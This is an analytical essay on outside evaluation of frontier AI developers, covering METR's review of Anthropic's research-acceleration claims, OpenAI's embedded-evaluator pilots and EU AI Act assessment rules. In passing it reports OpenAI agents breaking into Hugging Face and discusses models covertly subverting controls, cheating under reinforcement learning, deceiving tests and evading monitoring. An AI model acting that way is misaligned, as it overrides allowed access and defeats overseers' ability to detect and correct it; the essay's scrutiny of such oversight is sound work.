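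A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

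In the private version of the Risk Report, Anthropic was less certain that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version's central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

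The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's estimates. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was well below the threshold, while the company thought it might be above it.

METR published its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagrees about the warning threshold, which it thinks those models had plausibly already crossed. Chan and Huamani report that METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

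METR had criticised this part of Anthropic's risk reporting before. When METR (2026) reviewed the February edition in May, it found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The claim rested partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

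METR handled that dispute openly by publishing its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the original. A company can improve its report by correcting a mistake after seeing a draft review, but readers may never learn about the mistake if the reviewer publishes only the updated review.

In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low but rejected part of the company's argument. Those objections make it hard to dismiss METR as a captive evaluator, though it has not yet had to tell the public that Anthropic's central judgement about risk was wrong.

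Readers of the November assessment have drawn stronger conclusions than METR did. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, so Cotra's conclusion relies on the public text.

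### The job offer

One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the project. The person received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed the person's work.

The arrangement was better than disclosure alone, because someone with access to the redacted evidence could look for bias. It was weaker than taking the person off the project, because a reviewer can catch a doubtful calculation but may not notice that an interviewer didn't ask an awkward question. But removing them might have harmed the work considerably, since the team had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff.

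It is unclear which result Anthropic would have wanted. Chan and Huamani report that the company was preparing to go public later that month, and investors might welcome faster progress. But the finding could also suggest that Anthropic had crossed a safety threshold and had not been fully candid about it. The conflict of interest still mattered, because someone hoping for a job may avoid upsetting a future employer in many small ways unrelated to the headline number.

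The team also had a conflict that a colleague's review could not remove, because everyone at METR has an interest in keeping its access to companies. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect that access in future. It has much to lose if its relationship with Anthropic ends, since its list of updates includes seven other reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026, among them the companion review.

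### Whether disclosed redaction is enough

Anthropic might have shown METR much less without the right to redact, because a company is unlikely to show outsiders its best research methods if they can publish them. Secrecy can also serve safety. If rapid progress is dangerous, a report that helps other developers move faster could increase the danger. Without METR's visit, the public would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own statements, such as its August claim that it had not yet reached a factor of two.

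METR's right to describe the effect of the redactions also protects readers against manipulation through selective redaction. Suppose METR had seen ten indicators, five pointing to an acceleration of about 1.5 and five to about 2.5, and Anthropic had removed the five higher ones. The public evidence would then suggest 1.5, but METR could publish its estimate of 2 and tell readers that it depended on evidence they couldn't see.

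The same terms don't protect readers if METR is wrong. It might have misread two of the missing indicators or given one of them too much weight, and nobody outside could find the mistake. This is a serious possibility because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within the team. Readers lose little by relying on a competent evaluator's summary when the evidence clearly points one way, since another evaluator would probably have written much the same, but they lose more when competent people who have seen all the evidence disagree.

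*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before METR's report, made a broader argument against opaque judgement. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger of losing control of AI. An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see the accounts because accountants share detailed rules, but METR's team had to decide for itself how to combine an index, 15 interviews and confidential indicators.

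On 27 November, the chair of a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

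White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, despite METR's criticism of the company's August report. This is some confirmation from people who have seen all the evidence, but it can't replace an outside check, especially when the company chose what the public would see.

METR's terms seem good enough to make its criticism of the Risk Report credible. The criticism depends mainly on comparing two documents, and Anthropic could easily have contradicted a misleading account of the private one. The terms are much less adequate for the claims that 80% of the acceleration came from AI and that no bottleneck is in sight. These claims matter most for forecasts. Mowshowitz, for example, cites the lack of clear bottlenecks alongside a naive extrapolation in which AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

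Anthropic could have a second evaluator check these claims without revealing the records to competitors. The evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could study the records METR used and write its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, though they may not have the right expertise. If the second estimate was also about 80%, readers would not have to rely on METR alone for the figure. They would also learn something from an estimate of 40%, which would show how much the verdict depended on judgement.

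Anthropic could also publish the evidence later. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would let companies withhold information only for a limited time. An estimate of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models in 2026 may be valuable to a competitor now, but it will soon be out of date if progress is as fast as METR thinks.

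## OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators

AI companies were promising to admit more outsiders before METR had finished its work at Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave METR and the research group Redwood Research six days to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics thought METR had too little time and access. In September, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to host embedded evaluators and said they would get "employee-like access".

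Later that month, Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that staff use. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

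The White House accord of 29 September added a joint commitment by large AI companies. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who can assess AI. Still, New York's hiring law shows that even a written definition can allow auditors who do other work for the client. Without any definition, an evaluator's independence depends mostly on its contract with the developer.

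### The terms of the four agreements

OpenAI announced its first contracts of this kind on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

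The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| Term | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
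| Length | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Model internals | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | — | — | — | None, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks |
| OpenAI approves staff | — | — | — | Yes |
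| Own tools | — | Yes | Designs its own searches and experiments | Some |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | — | — | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Who sees the full report | — | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | — | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR decides what to look for in the reinforcement learning run it examines, but doesn't choose the run. Using the largest run is fairly safe, because OpenAI can't easily swap it for one that makes the company look better. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

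Apollo is sending six people. If they all work full time, their four months come to about 100 person-weeks, almost four times what METR spent at Anthropic. That should be enough for a substantial investigation, provided OpenAI lets them see what they need.

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, since the evaluators will handle valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use a vague ground such as confidentiality to exclude an outspoken critic. Requiring OpenAI to give Transluce a written reason for each rejection would reduce this risk.

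### When employees tell an evaluator something

Apollo may talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can't publish information from those conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation "attestation", meaning a statement by the company rather than the technical kind that secure hardware provides.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three days in October. Apollo then has a few options:

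1. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records, and publish the finding if the records show it.
2. It can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and publish it if OpenAI agrees.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because asking for confirmation gives OpenAI a chance to correct mistakes. The engineer may have misremembered or been talking about a test system, and a mistaken remark in a public report could do the company real harm.

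But OpenAI can decline to confirm a true statement. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement about monitoring, but might not learn that someone had switched the monitoring off. The rule matters most when Apollo has no other evidence, which is more likely if it has limited access to records.

Asking for confirmation can also expose the engineer. If only four people knew about the gap, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee could therefore hardly complain to Apollo about the company in confidence.

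### Results about unreleased models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. But its agreement bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models.

This could make an accurate report misleading. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 30% from a newer internal model. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. Readers might conclude that the test works well, although it misses most deceptive answers from the model that OpenAI's own staff are using.

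OpenAI has commercial reasons for the ban, because results about an unreleased model could reveal its abilities to competitors. Transluce is also assessing OpenAI's tests rather than certifying its models, and it can learn a lot about a test by running it on released models. But if the most serious dangers arise before release, as Apollo argues, the ban prevents the public from seeing the evidence it most needs.

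A time limit would solve much of the problem by letting evaluators publish results about a model once OpenAI releases it, when the results would reveal fewer secrets. Transluce's announcement doesn't say whether this will happen.

### Requests that OpenAI turns down

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

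This gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, because a refusal may look worse than the records would. It also lets readers see gaps that redaction rules don't cover, such as the part of METR's assessment that Anthropic dropped.

The list of refusals still needs careful reading. If OpenAI grants 19 requests for minor documents and declines one for the logs of its newest model, the 95% approval rate is a poor measure of Transluce's access. Transluce also can't ask for records it doesn't know exist. Staff could tell it what to ask for, which is one reason that access to people matters even when an evaluator can't publish what they say.

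An evaluator may also avoid asking for things it expects to be refused. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in the first six weeks, even though it takes no fee.

Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or directly to the committee. Apollo Research has similar rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It used these rights within three weeks.

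### Apollo's complaint about its access

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's description a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision during talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

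Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might widen the access later. The original plan did have two stages, in which Apollo would assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests do not get models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

But even for the first stage, OpenAI had announced access to several models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and monitoring systems. If Meinke's description is right, OpenAI has offered less than it announced. Access to one part of one model's training might help Apollo assess the first claim for that model, but it would reveal almost nothing about the third, because training records don't show what models do once staff start using them.

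Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, similarly concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, perhaps because it hoped for better terms later or thought limited access was better than none.

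The dispute also shows that Apollo is willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. But the talks are continuing, and OpenAI could respond by widening Apollo's access, leaving it unchanged or ending the pilot.

### How far the programme falls short of the pledge

Even before this dispute, critics said none of the four evaluators had the same access as an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Von Arx said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

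Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

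Ahmad replied by defending a different kind of access from the one Altman promised. An employee who finds something worrying can follow it up, for example by asking a colleague in another team, while an evaluator with a list of approved records and people has to persuade OpenAI first. Still, it makes sense to choose records according to the claim under test, and few ordinary employees can see everything either.

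OpenAI had signalled some of its conditions before November. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles the company published on 22 September, under which developers could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them. The delay is useful if an evaluator finds a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But readers judging the company's safety work also need to know that the flaw existed before the evaluator found it.

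Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for voluntarily choosing credible evaluators and important subjects, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge and hopes it will lead to something that comes closer.

### Goodfire's role

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to look inside OpenAI's models and help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

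Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit more from an outside specialist who helps them than from one who only evaluates their work. But if Goodfire later audited training methods it had helped fix, it would be reviewing its own work. Its publications are also less useful as a check on OpenAI unless it has committed to reporting on particular claims whatever it finds.

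Goodfire has ties to both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman noted in criticising AEF-1. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

Refusing so much money suggests that Goodfire cares about staying separate from OpenAI. But its shareholders, including Anthropic, could profit from a later bid by OpenAI. Anthropic could also profit from a report that damaged OpenAI, its competitor, and these interests may not cancel out.

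### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nolan reports that OpenAI did not name the organisation. Attention turned to METR partly because Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but this does not establish that METR received the information.

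In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

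Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. The letter says Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can follow a team's usual practice in good faith and still break a written policy. To decide who is right, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and what the rules said at the time. OpenAI has not published these details.

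US Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, explained that California law generally protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who report to private organisations. Bullock thought this limit was probably right, though it didn't settle whether the dismissals were fair.

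The dismissals matter to the evaluators whatever the truth about them. Korbak and colleagues say the affair has made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator may have good access to documents but hear little from the people who could explain them. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A list of approved employees partly does this, because those on it know they are allowed to talk, but it may make everyone else more nervous.

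### Which terms threaten independence

Some terms could make the report an evaluator writes, before any redactions, weaker or more favourable to OpenAI. Others only reduce how much of that report the public can see.

OpenAI's control over scope is the most serious threat to the full report. Even completely honest evaluators may miss a problem if they can see only one part of one model's training. The prospect of future access could also affect their judgement. OpenAI's power to approve evaluators' staff is a smaller threat as long as the company uses it only for the stated reasons.

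The bar on publishing results about internal-only models mainly limits what the public can check. It does not by itself stop Transluce from finding a problem or telling the board's committee about it. Redaction has a similar effect. Apollo says OpenAI can't request it merely because a finding is unfavourable, but this helps only to a point because an unfavourable finding will often contain confidential information too. Attestation limits what Apollo can publish and may also make problems harder to find by discouraging employees from talking.

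More access would therefore help the evaluators, but not necessarily readers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. An evaluator could read every message on OpenAI's Slack and still publish only a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. A narrower investigation could be more useful if the evaluator tested a specific claim, such as that OpenAI's monitors catch planted sabotage attempts, and published the method and the failure rate.

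The public won't see Transluce's unredacted findings, but the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the OpenAI company it controls. Those nine have duties to the company's investors as well as to the foundation's mission. A committee led by the other two directors would be a stronger check than one drawn mainly from the nine.

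## Self-assessment and outside evaluation under the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic set their evaluators' access and rights by contract. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, regulates some of these matters. It lets companies do their own checks on most of the systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of the most advanced models usually have to bring in outside evaluators, at least if they follow the EU's code of practice.

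### Two routes for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must show that it meets requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Under internal control, the provider checks the system itself and declares that it conforms. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to examine the provider's quality system and documentation.

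| System | Route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition and emotion recognition | Notified body, or internal control if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whatever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

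The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules were due to take effect that August, but the technical standards and many national authorities were late. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design for years without assessing it, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to assess its tool first. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of when they were launched.

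Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes these standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes.

Standards can also affect whether a provider may assess itself. Applying them lets a provider of biometric systems choose internal control. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess themselves, but a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. Providers of hiring tools use internal control whether or not they apply standards. Standards still matter for these tools because the Act requires an "appropriate"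 level of accuracy, and without a standard the provider largely decides what that means.

Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, much as employers in New York choose and pay their auditors. The 2026 amendments create an exception for systems under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If a company builds a face recognition system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission chooses the notified body and the company pays.

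### A hiring tool under internal control

Suppose a company finishes a program in January 2028 that ranks job applicants. To sell it in the EU, the company goes through these steps:

1. It classifies the tool. Recruitment software is on the Act's high-risk list, though a provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to pose no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. A tool that profiles people, as this one does, can't use the exemption.
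2. It writes the technical documentation, which covers the design, the training data, the tests and the results. The company chooses the tests. Suppose it reports that men and women score above the median equally often, but not that men take 15 of the top 20 places.
3. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, that the documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the way it designed and will monitor the tool matches the documentation.
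4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.
5. It registers the tool in a public EU database, along with the declaration and the instructions for use.
6. It sells the tool to employers and monitors how it performs.

Outsiders see nothing until step 5. The instructions must give the tool's accuracy and known limitations, but the company writes this summary itself. The documentation and full test results stay with the company unless an authority asks for them. New York City requires an outside audit and published impact ratios for such a tool, while the EU requires neither.

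An authority that does ask can do much more than a reader of a New York audit. It can demand the documentation and data, rerun the company's test at the cut-off employers actually use, and find the imbalance in the shortlist. If the company also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool, the AI Office does the inspecting. The office can enter premises, copy records, question staff, appoint outside auditors, and fine a company that resists up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so.

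A provider that uses the exemption at step 1 must still register its system and keep a written assessment. But the 2026 amendments removed from the registration form the provider's short summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption. A rejected applicant or a journalist will be able to see which ground the provider claims, such as a narrow clerical task, but not why it thinks that ground applies. Authorities can request the full assessment.

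### When developers of advanced models need outside evaluators

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest ones apply to models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping people make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Developers that haven't signed must show compliance in some other way.

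The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the safety rules. With two exceptions, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model before release, in addition to their own staff.

One exception to outside evaluation covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, a developer releasing a cheaper version of an existing model can skip the outside evaluation if the new version scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer foresees no materially different dangers and knows of no change that would materially increase the risk. The developer makes this judgement itself. It may compare the new model with one released before the Code that no outsider evaluated, as long as it has no reason to think the old model's risks unacceptable. The exception is sensible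 for minor updates, since repeating a full evaluation would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But benchmarks of ability reveal little about whether a model has become more deceptive, and a developer that hasn't tested for deception may honestly know of no change.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception doesn't specify what contract terms the developer must offer. An evaluator might refuse a contract that gave the developer a broad right to redact, and the developer could then report that its search had failed.

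To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They also need good information security and must agree to protect confidential information. None of these conditions concerns who owns or funds the evaluators.

The Code is more demanding about access. Developers must give outside evaluators adequate resources, following the same principles they apply to their internal teams. Depending on the test, these can include data from inside the model, its written reasoning, relevant training data, earlier test results and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to them. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible.

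After release, signatories must keep giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. As written, these terms protect publication better than the arrangement that lets Anthropic permanently redact METR's evidence. But they apply only to models on the market, so they wouldn't help Transluce publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

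### Who counts as independent

The AI Office is working on the missing test of independence. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss what to require of evaluators whom developers engage under the Code. Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of 21 October, describes the AI Office's proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

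Operational influence is a useful addition because a developer can steer an evaluator it neither owns nor pays, for instance by controlling the evaluator's access. How the office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria. If it adds them up, a highly skilled team with close ties to the developer could outscore a competent team with none. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol avoids this by taking the lowest grade. The office also chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so some may have helped write the rules for their own organisations, as happened with AEF-1.

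### When the Commission tests a model itself

Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It therefore doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by the developer.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains that the draft would let the Commission demand the model's weights and the same access as the developer's employees, and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the tests. This would make it harder for a developer to behave differently during an official test, as Volkswagen did.

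Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, supports these powers but finds the rules on experts' independence too weak. The draft only requires the Commission to take into account ownership, management, contractual and similar ties from the previous 12 months. Experts wouldn't have to declare conflicts of interest. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare interests going back five years.

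But the field has few experts, and many of them work for AI developers. Uuk therefore proposes that, until August 2028, only current ties to a developer would disqualify an expert. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year would also disqualify them. From the start, experts would have to wait 12 months after their appointment before joining a developer, which would deal with job offers like the one a METR team member received from Anthropic.

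The draft also doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, even in summary. If the final rules don't either, outsiders might not be able to read, let alone reproduce, the most thorough evaluation of a model.

### Levels of access

Neither the Code nor the Act says exactly how much access is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which they match to a standard in the Code:

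| Level | What evaluators get | Standard in the Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, sometimes its reasoning, and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change in ability |

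These levels describe access, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe confidence. The proposal treats time as a separate aspect of access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days.

With more access, an evaluator could work out a model's size and design from word probabilities, or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure interfaces can probably control these risks. Some audits may not need full access. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, data from a single hidden layer gave almost all the benefit of inside access, which suggests that AL2 would sometimes be enough.

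A shared scale would at least let readers compare reports. An evaluator that found nothing dangerous at AL1 has shown much less than one that found nothing dangerous at AL3. But if the developer decides whether its new model is a minor update or a step change, it also decides how closely outside evaluators can examine it.

### The case for letting companies check themselves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the developers' view of outside assessment. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it argues that outsiders can complement a company's internal checks but not replace them. The report doesn't cover compliance with regulations, so it is not a defence of the EU's internal control as such, but several of its arguments apply:

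- Expertise. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Outsiders may spend their time rediscovering known results.
- Secrets. A full rerun may require prompts, methods or infrastructure that the company can't safely share, so assessors should get only the minimum they need.
- Speed and cost. Reruns and new tests take a lot of time and computing power.
- Scarcity. Few organisations can do this work well, and few people combine skill in testing models with knowledge of, say, biological weapons.
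- Consistency. Without technical standards, assessors work in different ways and their results are hard to compare.

For the EU's ordinary high-risk systems, scarcity seems the strongest of these arguments. If every hiring tool, exam grader and credit scorer needed assessment by a notified body, long queues might form, and small companies would suffer most. Secrecy is a weaker argument, because notified bodies and regulators already handle confidential documents in other industries. The expertise argument supports internal testing, but it doesn't justify having no outside check.

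*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, makes a similar case about advanced models. It objects to a draft of the Code that would have given outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, and argues that the Code should recognise outside research and rewards for reporting flaws after release. The final Code provides for "adequate" access instead. Research after release is valuable, but it can't prevent harm from a model that should not have been released.

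Liability under the Act gives a provider a reason to check its product properly even without an outside assessor. A provider that signs a declaration of conformity takes responsibility for it. A large company that breaches its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher.

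### What a declaration is worth without an inspection

The threat of a fine works only if someone is likely to discover the problem:

expected fine = chance of an inspection × chance that the inspector finds the fault × fine

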